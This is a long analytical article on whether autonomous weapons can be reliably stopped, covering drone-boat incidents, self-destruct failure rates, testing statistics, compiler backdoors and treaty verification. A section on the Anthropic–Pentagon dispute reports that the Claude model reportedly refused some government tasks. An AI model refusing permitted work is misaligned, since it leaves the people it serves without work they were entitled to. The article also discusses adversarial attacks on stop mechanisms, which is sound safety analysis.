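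Suppose a turret is turning at 60 degrees per second when it loses power, and friction takes half a second to stop it. It turns another 15 degrees, which moves the point of aim by about 260 metres at a range of one kilometre. The gun may also keep firing. Many automatic guns use the energy of each shot to load the next, so cutting power to the turret's motors does not stop the gun from firing unless it also releases the trigger.

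Ignoring air resistance, a 10-kilogram drone that loses power at a height of 100 metres falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands at 160 kilometres per hour, with as much energy as a one-tonne car moving at 16 kilometres per hour. If its motor stops at 1,000 metres, a fixed-wing munition that glides eight metres for every metre of height it loses could come down anywhere within eight kilometres, an area of about 200 square kilometres. A missile's rocket motor often burns out within seconds of launch, so there may be no engine left to switch off.

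The factory rule is therefore nearly the opposite of what is safe for aircraft. Hovering is a category 2 stop, which a factory would not accept in an emergency, but it is usually the safest thing a drone can do for the first minute. The best solution is to cut power to the firing circuit at once, as an independent cutoff does, but keep the motors and steering powered until the machine has reached a place where it can come down.

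That place has to be within reach. If a drone has five minutes of battery left and needs three to fly to an empty field, it can hover for at most two minutes while it waits for further orders.

### The US Navy's drifting boats

A boat seems easier to stop safely, because it floats when its engine is off. In 2025 the US Navy tested uncrewed boats for a programme meant to deliver thousands of drones, and several of them stopped without an operator ordering it. These halts therefore don't show whether software carries out a stop order, but they do show what can happen around a machine that has stopped.

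In May the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that ran on Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. They became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked through the night until nine the next morning to tow them ashore. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled.

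Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. Anduril replied that the failures reported in the press were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests and that competitors had supplied the stories. Both replies may be fair, but in them neither the Navy nor Anduril disputed that the boats idled and needed towing.

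In July 2025, a drone boat stalled off the California coast. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it in August 2025. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error were to blame, including breakdowns in communication between the onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment.

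If a boat travelling at 15 metres per second is 100 metres behind one that stops dead, it has less than seven seconds to turn or brake. The stopped boat must signal to the others that it has stopped, and they must be able to detect it even if its radio has failed. Ordering the whole group to halt does not remove the problem, because boats that receive the order at different times will stop at different times.

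In August a worldwide outage of the satellite network Starlink left two dozen uncrewed boats stranded off California for almost an hour, according to *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026). It is unclear whether the boats stopped because they were designed to do so when they lost contact. Either way, a current of one metre per second would carry a stopped boat 3.6 kilometres in an hour, possibly into a shipping lane or an enemy's waters. The boat could avoid drifting by using its engines to hold position, but only if it could still determine its location.

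### Staying stopped

A stopped weapon also has to stay stopped. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a Californian harbour when the uncrewed boat's engine started. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

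According to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), the boat was in neutral with its autonomy mode off when an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock. The software then tried to keep the boat 80 metres away from every other object, including the support boat at the other end of the towline. The support boat's captain had no way to take control of the uncrewed boat. After he fell into the water, it turned and advanced towards him until another captain put his own vessel between them. A third boat pulled him out three minutes after the trouble began.

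Keeping 80 metres away from other objects is a sensible rule on the open sea, but it became dangerous because the boat was tied to one of them. The fix was a physical button on the boats that blocks accidental commands, and a prominent display of each boat's mode. Anyone who has to approach a halted weapon needs a similar lock on the weapon itself, which they can see and operate and which a distant console cannot undo.

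### The South African gun accident of 2007

Shutting off the software does not always help, because the fault may be mechanical. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, an Oerlikon twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun swung away from its intended direction of fire and fired along a line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen.

The military's inquiry, whose findings the defence minister released in January 2008, blamed the accident on an undetected mechanical failure, a small pin that had sheared in the gun's traversing mechanism. The accident is therefore poor evidence about artificial intelligence or software that fails to carry out orders, although it entered the debate on autonomous weapons as a case of a robot killing its own side. An army spokesman had described the gun as computerised, and newspapers had speculated about a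 software fault.

It is better evidence of how little time an operator has to intervene. Each barrel of this type of gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, so the two together fire about 18 a second. If a person needs 2.5 seconds to notice the fault and press a switch, as in the earlier munition example, the gun will have fired about 46 rounds by then. In the most extreme case that Scharre describes, an autonomous weapon keeps firing until its magazine is empty. A fast gun may reach that point only a few seconds after a person could have stopped it.

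Mechanical protection can act sooner. A solid block on the mount can keep the barrel from turning towards the crew's own side, and a switch on the turret can break the firing circuit whenever the barrel leaves its permitted arc. Neither depends on a computer or a person to act, but both must be strong enough to withstand the failure, and somebody has to move them whenever the gun moves to a new position.

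### Calling off a bomb or missile in flight

Armed forces already call off some attacks after releasing the weapon, mostly by making it miss. A laser-guided bomb steers towards a laser spot that an aircrew or a soldier on the ground keeps on the target. To abort, the operator moves the spot to empty ground, preferably chosen beforehand, and the bomb follows it.

This works only while the bomb has time to turn. If it can accelerate sideways at a constant rate a, the time it needs to move its point of impact by a distance D is

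time = √(2D / a)

At a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, about as strong as gravity, it takes 6.3 seconds to move the impact by 200 metres and 3.2 seconds to move it by 50. A bomb dropped from 6,000 metres falls for about 35 seconds, so an operator who needs 2.5 seconds to react can move the impact by 200 metres if the need arises in roughly the first three quarters of the fall. If it arises later, the bomb will land closer to the people the operator is trying to protect, possibly close enough for fragments to reach them.

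Switching the laser off is usually a poor substitute for moving the spot, because a bomb with no spot to follow continues on roughly the same course. Some newer bombs also carry satellite navigation and fly to stored coordinates if they lose the laser. Moving the spot can also fail, since smoke or cloud can hide it at any point. An ordinary satellite-guided bomb does not follow a laser and has no radio to receive new orders.

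Other weapons carry a camera and a data link, through which an operator can steer them away or give them a new destination. The link has to last until the operator decides, and the weapon needs as much time to turn as the bomb does. On 12 April 1999, a NATO airman was guiding a weapon towards a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia when a passenger train moved onto it. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the airman saw the train on his screen less than a second before impact. A second weapon, aimed at the other end of the bridge, also hit the train, and at least ten people died. NATO later acknowledged that the video it had shown to journalists ran at about three times its real speed, so the airman may have had longer than Clark suggested, though probably only a few seconds. He was already watching the bridge attentively, but by the time the train appeared it was almost certainly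 too late to steer the weapon away.

Some anti-aircraft missiles home in on the reflections from a target that a radar on the ground or on a ship illuminates. An operator can abort the attack by ending the illumination, which leaves the missile without guidance. But a missile on a good interception course is already heading for where the aircraft will be. If the aircraft flies straight on, the missile may still pass close enough for its warhead to explode, and a friendly pilot who does not know about the missile has no reason to turn. An aircraft that does turn, at three times the acceleration of gravity, moves about 135 metres off its expected path in three seconds, but only 15 metres in one.

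Missiles that carry their own radar or home in on heat need no illumination in their final approach, so they can be stopped only if they have a link for steering or destroying them. US air defence crews therefore have one order, "cease fire", that ends the firing but lets missiles already in flight continue, and another, "hold fire", that also calls for destroying those missiles. An officer who confuses the two may leave a missile in flight that should have been destroyed.

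### Self-destruction and its weaker relatives

Weapons that cannot receive an order may still have a built-in way to become harmless. The most detailed standard for this concerns landmines. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), distinguishes three mechanisms:

- Self-destruction automatically destroys the munition.
- Self-neutralisation automatically makes it inoperable but leaves it in one piece.
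- Self-deactivation makes it inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out for good.

Self-deactivation in this sense is permanent, whereas the operator of a supervised weapon can reverse its deactivation. A munition that has deactivated or neutralised itself still contains explosive. It is less likely to kill someone who steps on it, but fire, rough handling or a disposal mistake can set it off.

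For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, the protocol sets two limits. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one mine in a thousand able to function after 120 days. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up may fail in at most one in a hundred of the remaining mines, because

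0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

Out of 10,000 mines, 9,000 would then blow themselves up, 990 would go dead and 10 would remain live. A clearance team cannot tell those ten from the other 990, so it has to treat all 1,000 as live. If the self-destruct mechanism worked 99 percent of the time, the team would have only 100 mines to find, even if a much less reliable back-up left ten of them live. Both minefields meet the limit of one in a thousand, but the second is much easier to clear.

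Self-destruction usually needs a working battery, so a battery that dies early prevents it. The back-up still disables the mine in that case because it relies on the battery running out, but it works only if the mine's fuze needs the battery. A mine with a purely mechanical fuze would remain live.

The standard does little for someone who wants to stop an attack, because a mine can kill the wrong person during its first 30 days and still comply. A loitering munition that receives a stop order during its dive has to become harmless within seconds.

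### How often self-destruct mechanisms fail

Field results have been much worse than test results. Israel's M85, a small bomblet released in large numbers from artillery shells, has a self-destruct fuze, and tests had suggested that around 1 percent would be left unexploded. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites for Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation, and in 2007 estimated the rate at about 10 percent. At that rate, a shell carrying 49 bomblets leaves about five unexploded, compared with about one for every two shells at the test rate.

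One reason is that the self-destruct mechanism may share a weakness with the main fuze. If a bomblet has to arm itself before its self-destruct timer starts, one that fails to arm will neither explode on impact nor destroy itself later. Another is that test ranges tend to be flat and hard, while bomblets in war land in trees, in mud and on steep terraces.

American scatterable mines are a similar case. The Department of Defense had put the failure rate of their self-destruct mechanisms at about one in 10,000. US forces laid roughly 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War, so about a dozen should have remained. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office reported that a clearance contractor had found nearly 2,000 in a single sector of Kuwait. Even if no others remained elsewhere, that is 1.7 percent of the total, or about 170 times the expected rate. Some may never have armed and so were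 not live, but the contractor's staff still had to remove them.

The CBU-105, an American cluster bomb, is closer to an autonomous weapon. It releases 40 small warheads that search for vehicles with their own sensors, and each should destroy itself if it finds none. Human Rights Watch found some of them unexploded in Yemen in 2015, including several still attached to the canister that should have released them. These finds at a few sites do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many warheads worked. But a warhead that never leaves its canister may never start its self-destruct sequence.

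These rates describe munitions that had hours or days to become harmless, and they do not apply directly to a drone with a different fuze. But they suggest that a planner should be wary of a 1 percent failure rate measured on a test range. If the true rate is 10 percent, a stop that relies on self-destruction fails ten times as often as the planner expects.

### Debris, capture and exposed troops

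Self-destruction in the air turns one falling object into many. If the charge breaks up a munition at 500 metres, a light fragment that falls at 30 metres per second takes about 17 seconds to reach the ground, and a wind of 10 metres per second carries it 170 metres. The blast throws heavier pieces in other directions. Over a field, self-destruction is much better than letting the warhead land intact, but over a crowded street it may be better to keep the munition flying, with its firing circuit open, until it has left the city.

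Anti-aircraft missiles generally destroy themselves after a miss so that they do not fall to the ground with a live warhead. In November 2022, a missile landed in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two people. Polish and NATO officials believed it was a stray interceptor that Ukraine had fired to defend itself against an attack.

An enemy may capture a weapon that stops intact. In 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone that had come down there almost undamaged. In August 2022 an Iranian ship in the Persian Gulf towed a Saildrone, an uncrewed American surveillance boat, and released it after a US warship and a helicopter arrived. Iran claimed to have captured another Saildrone in September 2026, but a US official denied it (Barrett, 2026, *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*). An armed boat would give its captors explosives as well as electronics.

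Designers can make a halted weapon erase its secret keys, which harms nobody. Making it blow itself up is more dangerous, because the people approaching it may be fishermen or the owner's recovery team. A boat can instead flood itself and sink, if its owner accepts losing it and leaving the warhead on the seabed.

Stopping a defensive weapon may also endanger the people it protects. Hall gives two American examples of autonomous defences: Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on ships, and the Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, which protects bases. If an enemy fires rockets at a base at random times, six times a day on average, switching the defence off for one minute while a friendly helicopter passes leaves a 0.4 percent chance of an attack during that minute. If a full shutdown takes an hour to reverse, the chance is 22 percent, and it is higher if the enemy can see that the gun is off.

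Crews therefore need a stop that blocks fire only at the helicopter, or only into the part of the sky it is crossing, and keeps the radar running. This leaves the base far less exposed than a full shutdown, but it works only if the system is tracking the helicopter correctly. If the track is wrong, the crew may have to shut down the whole gun and send everyone to the shelters.

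## How far obedience to a stop order can be checked in advance

A gun crew has to decide before an emergency how far to trust the switch that shuts down a faulty gun. Four parties face a similar decision about an autonomous weapon, and none of them can settle it by reading the weapon's program.

The operator needs to know whether the munition on the screen will stop if ordered to now, in the current weather and jamming. Friendly troops near the weapon need to know the same thing, but they cannot send the order themselves and may never have met the person who can. The government that buys the weapon can order tests and inspect the factory, but it depends on the supplier to explain how the software works.

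The enemy has more reason than anyone to doubt that a weapon will obey a stop order, but the least access to check it. After a ceasefire, soldiers in a trench need reason to believe that the munitions still circling overhead have stopped targeting them. A government that has signed a treaty on human control needs evidence that its rival is keeping to it.

The 2019 article in Technology and Society would put the burden of proof on manufacturers and the armed services that buy from them. Both would have to certify that a weapon is safe to use and hard to hack, under international standards that do not exist yet. The article also criticizes the United States for indemnifying weapon makers against battlefield accidents. A supplier that had to pay for failures would have a stronger reason to look for them.

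### Reliability and predictability

The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how consistently a weapon works as intended, from predictability, which is how well people can know what it will do in particular circumstances. In its example, a good anti-personnel landmine reliably and predictably explodes whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but the soldier who lays it cannot predict who will step on it or when.

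Stop orders can fail unpredictably or predictably. Suppose one munition fails to respond to one stop order in a thousand, for no reason that anyone has found. Another responds to every stop order until the last two seconds of its dive, and to none after that. If 5 percent of stop orders arrive in those two seconds, the second munition fails 50 times as often. But its operator knows exactly when an order becomes useless and can decide earlier. The first munition is still better for most purposes, although nobody can plan around its failures.

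Predictability also depends on the surroundings, since a munition that stops promptly over a desert may respond late over a crowded city.

### What the source code leaves out

A government could make the supplier hand over the source code, the version of a program that people write and read. But the weapon runs machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source code.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how a compiler can add a backdoor to a program without any trace in the source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that he knew. The login program's source code showed nothing wrong, but the alteration was still visible in the compiler's source code. He therefore added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert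 both alterations whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling this version once, he could delete the alterations from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the corrupted compiler produced another corrupted compiler, which in turn produced a corrupted login program.

A corrupted compiler could recognise the routine that handles a munition's stop orders and add an exception, such as ignoring every order after a certain date. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He warned that tampering at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a processor, is even harder to find.

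In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler proposed a partial remedy, which is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler and then use the result to compile the same source again. If the final program matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source, unless someone has corrupted both compilers in the same way. The check doesn't cover the processor or find honest mistakes in the source.

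Learned software is hard to read for a different reason. A neural network that recognises targets may consist of ten million numbers, called weights, set by training. A reviewer can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but no line in the file defines a truck. The article in Technology and Society shows a network that recognises a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but misidentifies them when they are tipped or turned, and overturned vehicles are common in battle. Image recognition has improved since 2019, but a buyer cannot tell from a higher score on familiar pictures which unfamiliar ones will cause a mistake.

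Even a perfect review covers only one version of the software. The buyer can compute a digital fingerprint of the version that passed and check that each weapon carries the same one. When the supplier sends an update, a digital signature shows who issued it, but not what it does. A maintenance technician working for the enemy might load a different program. As the ICRC points out, some systems keep learning after deployment, so after the first mission their software differs from the version that passed its tests.

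### The arithmetic of testing

Buyers who cannot read the software can still test it. If each stop order fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n.

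| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at ten test flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 820 years |

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs some 4,700 trials to support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand. Even a munition with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 stops has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests.

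Engineers will repair whatever caused the failure. Strictly speaking, the count of successes then returns to zero, because the earlier ones belong to a program that no longer exists. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined statistical models that give credit for repairs. In one example program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. But testing finds the frequent faults first, and each remaining fault takes longer to appear. One standard used for aircraft is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet that standard, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*,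 likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

Stop orders are easier to test in advance than flight controls because they are rare. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing to meet the aircraft standard. A program that receives one input a month would need 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. At that speed, a cutoff circuit on a laboratory bench could process three million stop orders in three and a half days.

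Bench testing covers only the circuit, though. Testing the link, the turn away from the target and the landing requires flights. Testing the operator is harder still, because 3,000 trials can't all surprise the same crew. After the first few, the crew expects a mistake and looks for it.

Buyers might try to reduce testing by fitting two stop mechanisms. If each has passed 3,000 tests, each should fail no more than about once in 1,000 stops, and if they fail independently, both should fail together no more than about once in a million. Butler and Finelli object to assuming independence in backup software, because experiments cannot establish it at such low failure rates. Suppose that each mechanism fails once in 1,000 stops, and that one in a hundred of the first mechanism's failures has a cause that also disables the second, such as a cracked connector. The two then fail together about once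 in 90,000 stops, 11 times as often as the buyer believes, and 3,000 tests would almost certainly not reveal the shared cause.

### When the enemy chooses the conditions

The 3/n rule works only if the tests fairly sample the conditions in which people will use the weapon. Three thousand stops over one test range in one week of good weather are a poor sample, and an enemy will deliberately create conditions that make it less representative.

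Suppose a particular pattern of radio pulses makes a munition ignore stop orders, and the pattern occurs by chance in one mission in 10,000. The pattern has a 74 percent chance of never occurring in 3,000 tests. If it doesn't occur, the tester reports a failure rate below one in a thousand, which is true as an average over random conditions. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can transmit it on every mission, raising the failure rate to 100 percent without any change to the munition.

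The enemy can similarly fool the software that recognises targets. The ICRC cites research in which small stickers on a stop sign made image-recognition software classify it as a speed limit sign. Few people on city streets try to fool a car, but an army has to assume that its opponent is always trying to fool its weapons.

Simulation allows many more tests, but its designers have to know which situations matter and reproduce them faithfully. A pulse pattern that nobody thought to try on the test range will be missing from the simulator too. The ICRC notes that checking whether a simulation is accurate can become an endless task.

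Armed forces can also hire a red team, a group of specialists who try to make the stop fail and who find faults that random tests miss. If the team finds none after a month, that is encouraging, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from the result, because the team did not choose its attacks at random and the enemy may be more inventive. The enemy may also capture a munition and experiment on it for a year. A stop mechanism that is dependable in the first week of a war could therefore be much less dependable by the second year, and its owners may not notice the change.

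### What a proof can cover

Testing checks only some cases, while formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property in every case its model allows, including cases an enemy might choose. It suits a small cutoff that blocks current to the warhead without relying on the targeting software.

For such a cutoff, engineers might want to prove that once a valid stop order has arrived, the firing switch stays open until somebody resets it by hand. If the circuit has 20 bits of memory and 5 bits of input, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible combinations. A computer can check all of them and confirm that no single step breaks this rule, which means that no sequence of steps can either. Engineers could prove in the same way that the switch opens within three seconds of the last valid permission.

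Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system for them. This favours a small separate circuit over a stop routine spread through the main program.

The proof covers only a model of the circuit. In the real circuit, the switch contacts could still weld together in the heat, or current could reach the detonator through a wire missing from the model. The engineers may also have chosen the wrong property to prove. For example, a US Navy drone boat had a rule to stay 80 metres from other objects. It would have been easy to prove that the software followed this rule, but the drone boat capsized the boat towing it because it followed the rule.

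For a program that recognises targets, it is hard even to state what must be proved. To prove that it never labels a hospital as a headquarters, engineers would need an exact definition of a hospital in terms of pixels, and with such a definition they would have little need to train a network. Checking every possible image is also impossible. For black-and-white images of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

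Engineers can prove narrower things about a network. For one picture of a truck, they might prove that changing the brightness of every pixel by up to 1 percent never changes the network's label. But the proof does not show that the label is right, and it does not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels by far more than 1 percent. A government could therefore have strong grounds to believe that a munition will disarm when ordered to, but weak grounds to believe that it will attack the right targets if it receives no order.

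### Recent tests of military autonomy

In 2025 the US Air Force ran an exercise that paired people with AI systems to speed up the steps from finding a target to attacking it. According to an Air Force article quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), the exercise was meant to measure how the machine could "support, not replace" the human. Such an exercise can show whether people decide faster or better with AI, but it doesn't measure how often an activated weapon obeys an order to stop.

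The Air Force is also developing the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, described the pilot in 2022 as "calling plays" for the uncrewed aircraft. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, asks how to classify the human's role if the uncrewed aircraft temporarily leaves its mission to deal with a threat to the pilot. If the pilot has just called off the original attack, testers also need to know whether the aircraft will apply that order to the new target. They can't learn this from tests that cover only calling off planned attacks.

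DiNapoli argues that focusing on a human "in the loop" neglects the people who shape a weapon earlier, and that people should exercise control at several stages of development and use. On this view, testing is one form of control, because a commander who knows the conditions in which a stop order fails can keep the weapon out of them.

The US Navy's boat tests in 2025 show how hard it can be to count failures. If a single configuration error made all the Anduril boats idle in the May exercise, the exercise was closer to one failed trial than to a dozen. That would support the company's argument that failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests. But the other tests provide little evidence about that error unless they used the same configuration with a similar number of boats.

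### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of whether current AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons became part of a legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

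Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them today. He added that such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgement of professional troops and need guardrails that do not yet exist. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

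The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to letting a private company constrain military action. In March it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with the military and its contractors. The Justice Department argued that the restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and risk disabling military systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

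Anthropic challenged the designation under two different laws in two courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim". In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

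The appeals ruling also depended on what a buyer can know about a supplier's software. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The court also cited occasions when the model had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved them. Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

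Neither ruling depended on a measurement of how reliable Claude would be in a weapon, and Amodei's statement gives no failure rates. His claim that current models are not ready for such use needs less evidence than the opposite claim, because a system is not ready until someone has shown that it is. The Pentagon did not base its arguments on a claim that current models are ready. The dispute concerned a general-purpose AI model, so we can infer little from its outcome about the small image recognisers that guide today's munitions.

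Anthropic worried about a weapon that attacks when it should not, while the Pentagon worried about software that stops when it should not. Designers can often make one of these errors rarer by making the other more common. Requiring a permission signal, for example, prevents some wrongful attacks but causes some wrongful stops. Buyers need to know both error rates, because a munition that never attacks would get a perfect score on a test that counts only failures to stop.

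### Showing a rival that humans are in control

Rival governments have a harder time checking a weapon than a buyer does, because neither will let the other examine its software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered how a treaty could ban autonomous weapons, except for some defences against incoming missiles and shells, while still allowing remotely controlled ones. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that seeks limits on military robots.

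Researchers have judged it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. A remotely controlled weapon that can already find, track and rank targets might need only a software switch to start attacking by itself. Even if an inspector approved its program, a technician could replace it the next day. A missile silo is easier to check because it takes months to build and is visible from space.

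Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking individual attacks afterwards:

1. The operator's console saves a record of the moments before each attack, including the video on the screen, a view of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and commander.
2. A tamper-proof "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, turns the record into a short code called a hash and adds the time. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash.
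3. The government keeps the record. Inspectors periodically collect only the hashes and times, which reveal nothing useful about the attack.
4. A second glass box on the weapon notes when it fires and stores the hash that the console sends.
5. If somebody suspects that a weapon attacked by itself, inspectors ask for the record and check it against the hash.

If the console's box records a command at 14:03:07, that command could have caused a shot at 14:03:12 but not one at 14:03:05. The boxes could record stop orders in the same way, showing whether a weapon received one and how many seconds it had left to obey. A munition that explodes destroys its own box, so it would have to transmit its records before impact.

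The scheme makes it very hard to alter a record later, but the hash seals whatever data the government put into the box, even if it is false. Even an honest record shows only that a person pressed the button. For example, it would have shown full human control when a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The records also cover only registered weapons, so inspectors would have nothing to check until after the attacks if a government secretly kept other weapons or switched its weapons to autonomous mode when war began.

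A chip in each weapon could also report a signed fingerprint of the software the weapon is running. But the rival would have to trust a chip in the weapon owner's possession, and Thompson's warning about tampering below the level of the program applies to chips too.

Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing in autonomous mode, which would be difficult to hide. This is plausible up to a point, since 3,000 test flights are hard to conceal from satellites. But a government that tested mostly in simulators, or that accepted a less reliable weapon, could hide much more.

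### Matching confidence to the tests

Calibrated trust means having as much confidence in a weapon as the evidence supports, separately for each set of conditions. Suppose a munition has the following test record:

| Conditions when the order was sent | Stop tests | Failures | Highest failure rate consistent with the tests (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, clear link | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
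| Searching, some jamming | 300 | 0 | 1% |
| Diving, some jamming | 60 | 1 | 8% |
| Diving, heavy jamming and decoys | 0 | – | No limit |

All 3,360 tests pooled together include one failure, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.14 percent. That figure is correct for the pooled tests, but it would mislead an operator whose munition was diving through jamming, where the failure rate could be more than 50 times higher.

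Personal experience is even weaker evidence. Fifty successful stops are consistent with a failure rate of 6 percent, even if conditions stay the same. An operator who has seen them may still feel certain about the next stop, and that certainty can contribute to the complacency that Hawley described in operators of automated systems.

Kendall, by then out of office, argued in July 2026 that simulations and exercises will be key to increasing trust between operators and the uncrewed wingmen, Defense News reported. Practice helps if pilots learn when the aircraft fails as well as when it works. A simulator in which every stop order succeeds would raise their trust without making the aircraft safer.

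Troops near the weapon need the same information in a simpler form, such as how far away to stay when the link is poor. Whenever the supplier changes the software, everyone should have less confidence in the stop order until new tests cover the change. In the conditions on the last line of the table, where nobody has tested the stop, an operator should launch only if the attack would be acceptable with no way to call it off.

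## Limits set before launch

An operator who cannot count on a stop order can still limit beforehand what the weapon can do. These pre-set limits cover time, area, target type and number of attacks. For example, a gun crew can load fewer rounds, and a drone crew can set a munition to disarm itself after twenty minutes.

People choose a pre-set limit before the attack begins, often with time to consult colleagues, so it does not depend on a communications link, an alert operator or a decision under pressure. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* observes that software "kill switches" help only while communications work and the weapon still responds to commands. However, a pre-set limit reflects only what people knew when they set it.

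### Scharre's argument about damage potential

Scharre uses "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon can do before a human regains control. It depends on the weapon's power, targets, rate of attack, ammunition and range, and on how long the failure lasts. He argues that an autonomous weapon always has a higher damage potential than an equivalent weapon that needs approval for each attack, because an operator who sees one attack go wrong can refuse the next.

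He compares four weapons that attack radars, and supposes that each has a fault and mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM is an American missile that aircrews fire at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes and has a narrow field of view, so it is unlikely to come across a wrong target. The Harpy loitering munition searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, which makes a mistake more likely, although it can still hit only one target. The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. A drone that needed approval for each shot would be about as risky as a HARM, but one that chose its own targets could attack many wrong targets before it ran out of missiles.

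Scharre emphasises the size of a failure because even a low failure rate can produce many failures. If a weapon had a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking each friendly aircraft it encountered, two million encounters would lead to about 200 mistaken attacks.

### Rate of attack times delay

A simple bound follows from this argument:

mistaken attacks before a stop ≤ the smaller of r × t and N

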